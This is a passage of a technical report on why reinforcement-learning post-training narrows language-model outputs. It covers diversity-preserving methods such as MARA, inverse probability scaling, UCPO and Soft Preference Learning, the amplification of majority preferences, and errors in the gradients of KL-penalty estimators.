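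The outputs of all the trained models were more varied in wording than the base model's but less varied in meaning, as measured by the average distance between sentence embeddings. MARA didn't reverse that loss, and with the usual penalty its outputs were the least varied in meaning of all.

The last column, which estimates how many functionally different replies each set of ten contains, looks better for MARA, but its standard errors are about 0.25, so MARA's lead over RLOO with the usual penalty could easily be chance. The version with a forward-KL penalty has a more convincing lead.

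The formula suggests why diversity might increase more in wording than in meaning. The bonus grows as a reply becomes less likely under the reference, whatever makes it unlikely. A good reply with unusual phrasing or extra length therefore gets a bonus even if it says the same thing as the anchor. This could hardly happen in the 1-or-2 task, because the two answers differed in content and there was almost nothing to rephrase.

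The molecule experiments show a similar pattern. GX-Chen and colleagues put MARA into REINVENT, a widely used reinforcement learning method for generating molecules as text. The reward combined a molecule's predicted binding to a protein, its drug-likeness, a limit on hydrogen-bond donors and whether software could find a way to synthesise it. A harder version allowed only amide couplings, a common and robust type of reaction. Each run was limited to evaluating 10,000 molecules.

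In the table, yield is the number of unique molecules above the score threshold. "Circles" counts how many structurally distinct regions they cover.

| Synthesis allowed | Score threshold | Yield, REINVENT | Yield, MARA | Circles, REINVENT | Circles, MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any route | 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 67 | 59 |
| Any route | 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 7 | 6 |
| Amide couplings only | 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 35 | 36 |
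| Amide couplings only | 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 8 | 8 |

MARA raised the average yield by 4% to 12%, and the increase was statistically significant in the first and last rows. At the higher threshold, it also needed about a tenth fewer evaluations to find its first 100 good molecules. But the number of distinct regions didn't rise meaningfully, and in the first row it fell significantly. The yield result was also sensitive to tuning. With a different setting of one REINVENT parameter, MARA's yield on the third row's task was 5,353, below REINVENT's 5,544.

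Additional unique molecules from the same regions provide little of the structural variety that chemists want. GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that MARA doesn't optimise for this variety.

One alternative is to add such variety directly to the objective. In *ProteinZero*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to propose amino-acid sequences that fold into a given shape. Their objective already included a KL penalty, but the model still converged on a narrow set of sequences, so they added a term equal to the average distance between the embeddings of the sequences in a batch.

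For proteins of up to 150 amino acids, their full method improved on the original model, raising the success rate from 84.5% to 90.1% and sequence diversity from 0.281 to 0.306. Putting diversity into the reward itself often made training unstable. As in the 1-or-2 task, collapse under a KL penalty doesn't show that the target was narrow, because training may not have reached it.

### Probability proportional to reward

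Another family of methods targets a distribution in which each output's probability is its reward divided by the sum of all rewards. In the example, A, B, C and D get probabilities of 0, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37. The average reward is 0.91 and the effective number is 3.0. Doubling an output's reward only doubles its weight, so small differences in reward can't produce the enormous ratios that exp(r/β) does.

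Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) reach this target by assigning a flow to every partial output. The flow into a partial output must equal the flow out of it, and the flow into a finished output must equal its reward. At each step, the policy chooses among branches in proportion to their flow. If one first step leads to B or C and another leads only to D, their flows are 1.7 and 1.0. The policy takes the first branch 63% of the time and then picks B 47% of the time, so it produces B with its target probability of 0.30.

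FlowRL adapts this approach to language models. Sinha and colleagues note that flow-based methods typically need specialised objectives, extra networks or a learned estimate of the sum of rewards.

Their own method, inverse probability scaling, works within ordinary policy gradient training. It divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome and treats that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. With this change, the gradient for an output's logit becomes

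$$r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k,$$

which is zero exactly when pᵢ is proportional to the reward. With the checker rewards and the reference probabilities, the logits of B, C and D now rise at rates of 0.10, 0.55 and 0.85. The unmodified rates are 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025, so the rarest correct answer now rises fastest instead of slowest. Sinha and colleagues prove that under exact updates, without a KL penalty, the policy converges to the reward-proportional target from any starting point.

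In training, they estimate pᵢ by counting how often each outcome appears in the group. If a group of eight correct replies contains five Bs, two Cs and one D, each B gets a scaled reward of 1.6, each C gets 4 and the D gets 8. Ordinary GRPO gets no reward gradient from such a group.

The main test used HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have a known, finite set of valid answers. The model has to find causal graphs that fit some observations, block structures that match a view from above, or logical formulas that fit a table of results. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B with a KL penalty in every case and measured the share of valid answers its samples covered.

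| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are large gains in coverage, though coverage doesn't measure how many invalid answers the model also gave. The FlowRL figures come from a competitor's runs, so they need some caution. On a small grid task, Sinha and colleagues found that FlowRL concentrated on one of several equally good regions and ended as far from the reward-proportional distribution as GRPO did, to the two digits reported. This is surprising for a method built to match a distribution, and it may reflect how they set FlowRL up.

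They also report large improvements over REINVENT on molecules. At a score threshold of 0.85, with any synthesis route allowed, the yield rose from 418 to 1,580. But this comparison replaced REINVENT's learning algorithm with scaled GRPO and didn't include plain GRPO, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the scaling.

Inverse probability scaling mainly needs a way to tell when two outputs are the same. In HypoSpace, a program can do this by comparing two graphs. In free text, nearly every reply is a different string, so each would appear once in its group, all the rewards would grow by the same factor, and GRPO's normalisation would remove that factor. The method would therefore be the same as GRPO unless a rule grouped replies by meaning.

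The estimates also depend on the group size and on the floor that Sinha and colleagues place under small probabilities to keep the scaled rewards from becoming too large. On causal graphs, coverage was only 17.6% with groups of four, barely better than GRPO. With a floor of 0.2, it was 43.9% with groups of 16, 25.6% with 32 and 42.2% with 64. The method also equalises only outcomes. In the grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, the policy reached both but used only a few of the paths to each.

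Unlike the KL-penalised target, this target has no reference to keep bad outputs rare. If the example also contained 1,000 poor outputs with a reward of 0.1 each, they would take 97% of the probability. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the target. Adding 1 in the original example raises the probability of the worthless output A from 0 to 15%. Reward-model scores have no natural zero and can be negative, so this approach is better suited to rewards from checkers. A KL penalty can reintroduce the reference, but this also restores some of the reference's preferences.

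### An even split over correct answers

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), by Lochab and colleagues, is designed for checkers. Let Z_c be the policy's total probability of a correct answer, q its distribution among correct answers only, and u an even split over them. For each prompt, the method maximises

$$\log Z_c-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q).$$

The first term rewards correctness, and the second penalises unevenness among correct outputs. For any positive λ, the only optimum splits all probability evenly among the correct outputs. The filtered model would be this same distribution if the reference were uniform.

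In training, the method keeps GRPO's total update for the correct replies in a group but divides it differently. With n correct replies, reply i gets the share

$$w_i=\frac{1-\lambda}{n}+\lambda\,\frac{1/q_i}{\sum_j 1/q_j}.$$

Suppose a group contains one B, one C and one D, and the policy still has the reference's 6:3:1 ratios. GRPO gives each answer a third of the update. With λ = 0.5, the shares are 0.22, 0.28 and 0.50, so D, the rarest answer, gets the largest share.

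Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition-style maths problems with no KL penalty. They compared UCPO with GRPO and five other methods for preserving diversity. The table gives percentages averaged over five sets of test problems.

| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, UCPO | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, UCPO | pass@64, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
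| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 72.4 |

UCPO raised coverage by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points over GRPO. Single-attempt accuracy hardly changed for the two larger models but fell by two points for the smallest. UCPO's lead over the best alternative is small, at most about 0.7 points. Solving one more AIME problem would add that much to the average, because two of the five test sets are AIME competitions with 30 problems each.

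Pass@k can't detect variety among correct answers, but a separate measurement gives clearer evidence of it. Lochab and colleagues calculated what share of the mathematical expressions in each correct solution didn't appear in the other correct solutions to the same problem. The average was 0.215 for UCPO, 0.182 for GRPO and at most 0.187 for the other methods. On the AIME problems, it was 0.218 for UCPO and 0.150 for GRPO.

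UCPO adds almost no computation to training, since it reuses the replies and probabilities that GRPO already produces. But as with MARA, it is difficult to decide what counts as one answer. In their analysis of collapse, Lochab and colleagues treat each correct answer as a cluster of solutions that share a strategy, but their formula for the shares uses the probabilities of individual replies.

Those probabilities vary enormously. If two correct replies have log-probabilities of −100 and −120, the second is about 500 million times less likely. Taken literally, the formula would give the second reply nearly all of the redistributed share, even if it were only a longer version of the first.

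## What happens to minority answers when people's preferences differ?

Even-split methods such as UCPO need a checker to decide which answers are correct. Many questions have no checker, and people disagree about which answer is better. RLHF's comparison data records that disagreement, but the KL-penalised objective can produce a model that almost always gives the majority's preferred answer, even when the majority is modest and the reward model has captured the split perfectly.

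### How a vote becomes a reward

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a person preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}=\sigma\bigl(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Training fits rewards to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose people compare two drink suggestions, and 80% choose coffee while 20% choose tea. If Δ is coffee's reward minus tea's, the average log-likelihood of the votes is 0.8 log σ(Δ) + 0.2 log(1 − σ(Δ)). Its slope is 0.8 − σ(Δ), which is zero when σ(Δ) = 0.8, so the best-fitting reward gap is log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39.

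The log-ratio formula then divides this gap by β. If the reference model treats the two answers equally, the target's odds of coffee are

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\log 4}{\beta}\right)=4^{1/\beta}.$$

At β = 1 the odds are 4 to 1, the same as among the people. At β = 0.1 they are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1. The table shows the majority answer's share of the target for this split and two splits closer to even.

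| Split among people | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | nearly 100% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this amplification and puts the usual β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to a power between 10 and 100. In its hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage and three other options get 20%, 15% and 10%. If rewards match those shares and the reference is uniform, the target at β = 0.1 recommends a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

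β = 1 is special only because Bradley–Terry rewards are log-odds. If a developer halves every reward, the matching β is 0.5. A reward model that learns gaps smaller than the true log-odds also amplifies the majority less than the table suggests.

An uneven reference also changes the result, because its odds multiply the odds from the reward. At β = 1, if the reference gives coffee a probability of only 10%, the target's odds of coffee are 4/9, so the majority's choice gets just 31%. If the reference gives coffee 90%, the target gives it 97%. At β = 0.1, the reward outweighs either reference and tea almost disappears. For the reference that favours tea, β = 0.39 restores the 80/20 split, but for the one that favours coffee, no positive β does. Tuning β therefore can't fix the problem, because the value that restores the split differs between prompts and may not exist.

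### A term that reproduces the split

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the near-disappearance of minority answers preference collapse, and stress that it can happen even with a perfect reward model. To find out how unevenly real reference models spread probability, they sampled pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one reply nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

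They suspect that much of this comes from differences in length. If so, the comparison shows little about opinions, because a long reply is rarer than a short one whatever opinion it expresses.

Xiao and colleagues then asked what term R(π), added to each reply's reward, would make the best policy proportional to exp(r). At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't help, so r plus the derivative of πR(π) must be the same for every reply. A matching policy also has r = log π plus a constant. Together these conditions give

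$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\bigl[\pi R(\pi)\bigr]=-\log\pi+\text{constant},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The two constants don't affect the optimum, because each adds a fixed amount to the average. The average of −log π is the entropy, so preference matching adds an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1. In the drinks example, it gives coffee four times the probability of tea.

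In practice, though, Xiao and colleagues' method produced gibberish, the usual problem with an entropy bonus. Their version of Llama-2-7B sometimes repeated the word "thank" over and over. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the model's typical probability per token, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They therefore kept the new term only for text whose reference probability exceeded a threshold, set between 0.1 and 0.5, and used the ordinary KL penalty for the rest. Hardly any long reply has a probability that high, so the experiments presumably applied the thresholds to single tokens, which the proof for whole replies doesn't cover.

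They trained both models on human comparisons of assistant replies and measured how far the policy's relative probabilities for pairs of replies diverged from the reward model's preferences. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, this divergence fell from 2.23 under ordinary RLHF to 1.57. At β = 0.1, the best improvement was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33. The largest improvement for OPT-1.3B was from 1.16 to 0.68.

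But although the method is built on an entropy bonus, entropy was lower than under ordinary RLHF in all 18 settings Xiao and colleagues tried, and replies were usually about twice as long. They suggest that the threshold concentrates the model on text the reference already finds likely. Their measure can't show whether minority opinions survived, because it compares whole replies and not the views in them.

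### Separate weights for entropy and the reference

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference but weaken its link to diversity. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the entropy part of the KL penalty its own weight α, while β applies only to the other part, the cross-entropy:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x\pi(x)r(x)+\alpha H(\pi)+\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\log\pi_0(x).$$

At the optimum, r + β log π₀ − α log π is the same for every output, so

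$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_0(x)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}.$$

Setting α = β gives the usual target. With α = 1, the reward term reproduces the people's odds, and a small β gives the reference little influence. With β = 0.1, coffee gets 76% if its probability under the reference is 10%, and 83% if it is 90%.

The reference's weak influence can lower quality. If the reference makes a garbled reply a million times less likely than a sensible one, that ratio shrinks to about 4 at these settings, and only the reward can keep the garbled reply rare. Slocum and colleagues found that quality did decline at large α, and that SPL worked best between the usual setting and α = 1.

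The formula is also the usual target with a temperature of α/β applied to whole replies. In tests on chat prompts with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, SPL offered a better trade-off between quality and diversity than raising the sampling temperature of a model trained with DPO, for all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model produced two stories about a Dr. Amelia and her father. At a sampling temperature of 1.4, it began to produce strings that weren't words. SPL at α/β = 2 varied the names and relationships and stayed readable.

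Minority solution methods also matter when a model can make many attempts. On the hardest school arithmetic problems, 128 attempts included a correct answer 58% of the time with SPL, 49% with DPO and 54% with DPO at a slightly higher temperature. On medium problems, plain DPO did best, with 85% to SPL's 81%. SPL's advantage on the hardest problems disappeared when both methods used min-p sampling, which discards very unlikely tokens.

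The closest test of opinions used 32 replies to each of 60 political statements. SPL at α/β = 2 produced a wider spread of agreement and disagreement than DPO. Slocum and colleagues didn't compare that spread with any population's views, so the experiment doesn't show whether SPL represents opinions proportionally.

### When the split is the wrong target

An 80/20 vote can mean that 80% of people want one answer and 20% want the other. It can also mean that everyone would prefer the same answer on reflection, but each person chooses wrongly one time in five. The Bradley–Terry gap is log 4 in both cases. If the disagreement comes from error, the best policy always gives the better answer, and a small β removes noise much as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues accept this point. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of their datasets, and they attribute much of that to noise.

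Factual questions are a clearer exception. If a fifth of raters believe a myth, a model that matched their preferences would assert it in a fifth of its replies. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts with no single correct answer. Their formula can't identify those prompts, so a developer has to choose them. People disagree about which questions are matters of opinion.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, similarly argue that a single standard may suit safety but not questions on which people of different cultures and beliefs disagree. They propose several reward functions, weighted so that the combined weight of those favouring a reply matches the share of annotators who favour it. Each reward function trains its own policy, so a user gets a consistent viewpoint instead of one drawn at random for each reply.

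Random draws are an odd way to represent a population, even on questions of taste. Someone who asks once sees one view and doesn't learn how many people share it. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and needs to know whether its customers split 90/10 or 20/80. A reply that described both preferences and how common each one is would help the chain more than one recommendation sampled in proportion to those preferences.

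With three or more answers, a policy that matches the reward model may not choose answers in proportion to how many people prefer each one most. Suppose 55% of people rank three options A, B, C and the other 45% rank them C, B, A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted equally to all three pairs gives rewards whose exponentials are in the ratio 1.14 : 1 : 0.87, so a preference-matching policy would choose B about a third of the time, even though B is nobody's first choice. B may be a reasonable compromise, however.

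### Can a trained model still take the other side?

A narrow default does less harm if the model can adopt another view when a user asks. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training towards one view weakens that ability. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposing values, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. They trained models to favour one side, then instructed them to answer from each side in turn. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

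Before training, Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88% of held-out questions. After supervised fine-tuning on one side's answers without a KL penalty, it was steerable on 0.9%. The share of questions on which it could identify which answer matched which side fell from 76% to 11%. Free-form writing was less affected. When the model was instructed to argue against its training, its average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full compliance.

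Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the collapsed models to identify which answer expressed which value. This raised steerability to 95%, while the models' default answers stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. Some of that recovery may come from the similar wording of the identification and steering prompts.

They also varied the KL penalty, reporting it as 1/β, which is converted here to β to match the rest of this report. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 but fell below 25% at β = 0.05. The default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every β, because every comparison favoured that side and unanimous preferences correspond to an infinite reward gap under the Bradley–Terry formula.

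RLHF on Llama-3.1 gave less consistent results. Weaker penalties made steerability fall faster on multiple-choice questions, but in free-form answers the runs with the weakest penalties ended up the most steerable.

Some of the RLHF runs used divided preferences, with labels favouring one side on 75% or 55% of the training questions. At β = 0.001, the model chose the majority side by default on 93% and 70% of held-out questions respectively, compared with 92% for unanimous labels. The formula would predict almost 100% in all three cases if the reward models had learned the true log-odds. With the 55/45 labels, however, the reward models scored the majority side higher on only about two-thirds of held-out questions, and such a small β amplifies a reward model's ranking even where it is wrong.

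Released models show a milder loss. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared three instruction-tuned models with their base versions on tasks such as predicting a person's survey answers from their earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. These models went through several kinds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reward maximisation. The paper's remedy was to fine-tune base models on many sets of answers, each from one person or source. This mostly preserved the base models' steerability and sometimes improved it.

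Dierking and colleagues also propose controlling the default directly. A developer chooses a distribution q over perspectives, and the training objective subtracts a second penalty, γ KL(p‖q), where p is how often the policy expresses each perspective. The optimum changes how common each perspective is but preserves the relative probabilities of replies within it, so it does not favour rare wordings. In the drinks example, if q is even, γ = 1 and the reference gives each drink equal probability, tea keeps at least 20% of the probability however small β becomes.

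In practice, another language model judges each reply's stance, and training matches the distribution of stances pooled across many prompts to a target. A model could therefore meet the target by being one-sided on every question, as long as the sides balance out overall. In two preliminary runs, the method moved the mix of stances on one value closer to its target, but the model learned to favour one side of another value. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method also preserves steerability.

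## Why does training often end narrower than its target?

In the 1-or-2 task, the target had the same mix of the two answers as the base model at every β, yet nearly all the unmodified runs ended with a model that gave only one. Training can miss its target because the model can't represent it, because the optimiser doesn't find it, or because the code follows the gradient of a different objective.

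### Targets that a model can't represent

Misspecification is the case where no policy of the trainable kind equals the target distribution. It can affect language models because they write one token at a time. To match the filtered model (the reference conditioned on a correct output), a policy has to weight each next token by how likely that token is to lead to a correct ending. If S is the reference's probability of finishing correctly from a given point, the filtered model's next-token probabilities are

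$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\pi_0(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,\frac{S(x_{\le t})}{S(x_{<t})}.$$

Suppose a checker rejects any text containing the word "bad". The reference model starts with X or Y equally often, and "bad" follows X 90% of the time and Y 10% of the time. The filtered model starts with X only 10% of the time. A program that blocks "bad" whenever it comes up would still start with X half the time. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) uses a banned word to illustrate the same difference.

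S is easy to compute if each token depends only on the last few, because a program can work backwards through all the possible states. No efficient general method exists for neural language models. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that computing S exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle, even for some simple conditions on how a text ends.

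Kim and colleagues prove that, for some models and checkers, no efficient model that writes token by token can match the filtered model. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some puzzles are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check). It uses texts that state a logic puzzle and then propose a solution. The filtered model only writes puzzles that have a solution, so an efficient model that matched it could quickly tell solvable puzzles from unsolvable ones by computing the probability of the puzzle's text.

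This theorem is about exact matches in the worst case. It doesn't limit how close an approximation can get, and a large network may estimate S well on ordinary problems. Still, matching the filtered model is much harder than memorising one correct output, which only requires a high probability for one token at each position.

### Why a small β favours concentrated policies

Dymetman argues that this difference in difficulty leads to collapse when β is small. For two policies π and π′ with success rates μ and μ′, the difference in their scores is

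$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=(\mu'-\mu)-\beta\,\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\bigr].$$

As β falls, the second term shrinks and the first stays the same, so any advantage in success rate eventually outweighs closeness to the reference.

Suppose training can reach only two policies in the checker version of the four-output example. The broad policy is correct 90% of the time and keeps B, C and D in the reference's ratios. The narrow policy produces B 99% of the time and A otherwise. Their KL divergences to the reference are 0.37 and 1.14. At β = 0.2 the broad policy scores higher, 0.83 to 0.76, but at β = 0.05 the narrow policy scores higher, 0.93 to 0.88.

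RLVR often uses a much smaller β. At β = 0.001, a 0.1-percentage-point gain in success rate offsets an extra nat of KL. If the correct answers are equally likely under the reference, one nat is enough to cut their effective number by 63%.

So if the most accurate policies a model can represent are also the most concentrated, the best policy it can reach at a small β is concentrated. Dymetman calls this a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee. The algebra is exact, but the claim that concentrated policies are the most accurate rests on general observations about what is easy for such models. If a model can represent a broad policy that is just as accurate and closer to the reference, the objective still ranks that policy higher.

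### The bigram experiment

Dymetman tested the prediction on a problem small enough to calculate exactly. Each output has three tokens, and each token is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which makes nine of the 27 correct. The reference model has mildly uneven random probabilities and is correct about 35% of the time.

The trained policy is a bigram model, so each token depends directly only on the one before it. The checker requires the last token to depend directly on the first, which this model can't represent. Dymetman trained the policy with exact gradients at different values of β.

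| β | Entropy (nats) | Effective sequences | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 12.4 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.2 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 000 (99.6%) |

With a very strong penalty, the entropy is about 3.1 nats, close to the reference's. The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats, or 7.4 effective sequences, and the exact target is practically identical to the filtered model when β is 0.1 or lower. The trained policy, however, ended with only one effective sequence. Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random reference models and found the same pattern. At β = 0.02, the policies were correct 99.6% of the time on average, with a mean entropy of 0.23 nats.

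The same family contained policies much closer to the filtered model. Total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. By this measure, the collapsed policy was about 0.67 from the filtered model, while the closest bigram policy that Dymetman found was 0.37 away. Another bigram policy had a forward KL from the filtered model of 1.0, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed policy.

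However, these closer policies are less accurate. The one with the low forward KL is correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference. The other must be correct at least 63% of the time, because the distance can't be smaller than the probability of a wrong output.

Misspecification also explains only part of the collapse. A bigram policy chooses the last token from the middle token alone, so to always be correct, it must let each middle token follow only one first token. This limits it to at most three of the nine correct sequences, for example 000, 111 and 222. It therefore can't match the filtered model's 7.4 effective sequences, but it can still produce more than one. Spreading the probability over three correct sequences in the reference's proportions gives the same success rate as 000 alone and a lower KL to the reference, so it scores higher at every positive β. The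 drop from three sequences to one must therefore come from training failing to find the best bigram policy.

The set-up is also harsher than ordinary fine-tuning, where a language model normally starts reward training as an exact copy of its reference. A bigram policy can't copy this reference model, because the reference's last token depends on both earlier tokens.

### The optimisation gap

The optimisation gap is the difference between the best policy a model can represent and the one training finds. Dymetman saw it most clearly after removing the bigram restriction, which let the last token depend on both earlier ones, so the model could represent the target. Training that started from the reference still collapsed at small β, even with exact gradients. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the outcome depends on the path training takes.

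The four-output example suggests that the reward narrows the distribution much faster than the KL penalty can widen it. After the three exact steps shown earlier, B is 12 times as likely as D, although the target keeps the ratio at 6. At that point the reward is still raising the logarithm of the ratio at a rate of 0.075, while a KL penalty with β = 0.001 would lower it at a rate of only 0.00026, nearly 300 times more slowly. The penalty can outweigh the reward only when almost every output is correct and the reward's effect has faded. By then D may be so rare that its logit hardly moves, because each output's update is proportional to its probability.

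*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies the limit of very small update steps. In its model, a policy trained without a KL penalty collapses onto the correct strategies that were most likely at the start, so the analysis keeps the penalty's coefficient β above zero while letting it shrink. But the penalty's effect on each update is proportional to β, so when β is small, a guarantee that holds for any positive β may take a very long run to make a visible difference.

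Training can make the best answer rarer while the average reward rises. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a problem with a single prompt, where the reference model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Every answer has its own logit and the gradients are exact, so neither misspecification nor sampling noise can be the cause.

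Before the policy in this problem comes within ε of the highest possible reward, it passes through a stage where the best answer's probability is about exp(−c/√ε), for some constant c. The gradient almost vanishes at this stage, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty doesn't help, because one weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is too weak to stop the best answer from becoming rare. The theorem shows only that such problems exist, though Huang and colleagues expect the same failure in practice because their example is so simple.

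Their remedy is to use a strong penalty but replace the reference with the current policy from time to time. Each round then makes a small, manageable improvement. If every round reached its target exactly, n rounds would give

$$\pi_n(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{n\,r(x)/\beta},$$

which is the original target with β divided by n. Ten rounds at β = 0.5 therefore aim at the same distribution as one round at 0.05. Resets can make a low-β target easier to reach, but they don't make it any broader. With a reward model that never gives ties, enough resets would lead to a single output. Huang and colleagues' guarantees concern the total probability of the best answers, so a policy that always gave the same best answer would satisfy them.

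*ARMOR* (2026) reports a similar loss in language models. It continued training into the phase where models start to over-optimise, using the best policy so far as the reference. The policy dropped valid reasoning paths despite the KL penalty, and the forward KL from the reference became much higher. The reverse KL penalises missing regions only slightly. In the example at the start of this report, dropping C and D altogether raised it to just 0.22 nats. *ARMOR* overstates this when it explains the loss by saying that the reverse KL doesn't penalise missing regions at all.

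### Penalties with the wrong gradient

Training programs can only estimate the KL divergence from samples. If ρ is the policy's probability for a sampled output divided by the reference's, the three common estimators are

$$K_1=\log\rho,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad K_3=\tfrac1\rho-1+\log\rho.$$

K1 and K3 both equal the KL on average, but K3 is never negative and is usually less noisy than K1. K2 is biased, but only slightly when the two distributions are close.

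Early RLHF programs subtracted K1 from the reward. GRPO instead adds K3 to the loss and differentiates it automatically. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain why this gives the wrong gradient. Changing the policy affects the KL by changing both the value of ρ for each output and how often each output comes up. Differentiating the estimate on a fixed set of samples captures only the change in ρ, whereas putting the estimate into the reward captures only the change in frequency.

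Suppose the reference gives a coin's heads and tails probability 0.5 each, while the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true KL is 0.37, and its gradient with respect to the logit of heads is 0.20. The last two columns show each estimator's average gradient.

| Estimator | Value for heads | Value for tails | Average | Gradient from the loss | Gradient from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.20 |
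| K2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| K3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

K1 gives the right gradient when used in the reward, but in the loss its gradient averages to zero, so it only adds noise. K3 in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign, which pushes the policy away from the reference. In the loss, K3 gives the gradient of KL(reference‖policy), which is twice as steep here. K2 gives the right gradient in the loss, even though it is the only one of the three with the wrong average.

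With K3 in the loss, Tang and Munos show that the optimum for a single choice among outputs changes from the usual exponential form to

$$\pi(x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(x)}{\lambda-r(x)},$$

where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the four-output example with the original rewards and β = 0.01, D gets 96.5% of the probability, and B and C get 1.5% each. The intended target gives D 99.99%. In this case the mistake would leave slightly more variety, so it can't by itself explain why policies end up too narrow.

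Sampling complicates this result. If the policy in the coin example gives tails a probability of only 0.001, the K3 gradient averages about 0.5, but it is only 0.0005 for a heads sample and about 500 for a tails sample. More than 99% of batches of eight contain no tails, so the penalty usually does almost nothing and occasionally makes a huge correction.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a family of open-weight models, identifies the same problem when a sampled token is much less likely under the policy than under the reference. DeepSeek fixed it by multiplying K3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that produced the sample. Differentiating this ratio supplies the missing part of the gradient. The training library verl has another fix, which *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes as combining the value of K3 with the gradient of K2. *Principled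 RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared K1, K2 and K3 on diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right, and found that only K2 trained stably. K3 caused spikes in the gradient, and using K1 in the loss let the policy drift.

Long texts add another error because many programs differentiate the KL penalty for each token separately, ignoring how a token affects the KL at later positions. Even an estimator that is correct for single tokens then gives only part of the gradient for the whole text.

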